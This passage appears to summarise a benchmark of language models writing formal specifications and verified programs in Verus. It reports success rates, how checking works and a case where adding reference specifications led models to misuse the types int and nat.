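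The benchmark checks a model's precondition by trying to prove it equivalent to the reference. It checks the postcondition by converting it into a program and running that program on a median of 268.5 correct and 2,610 wrong outputs per problem. When these methods fail, people compare the specifications. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 57.2 percent of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.7, the next best, on 27.2 percent. GPT-5.5's end-to-end score was 6.8 percent.

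A reference specification helped models write code on VERINA, but it did not help here. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.5 percent with the English description alone to 84.5 percent when the specification was added. Models often copied the types `int` and `nat` from the specification into the executable program, where Verus does not allow them. Lean uses the same types in specifications and programs, which may explain some of the difference from VERINA.

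The specification scores come from single attempts by models from spring 2026, so newer agents could probably improve on them. Serbanuta and colleagues reran only the proof task. They do not yet know how well their results will apply to customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.
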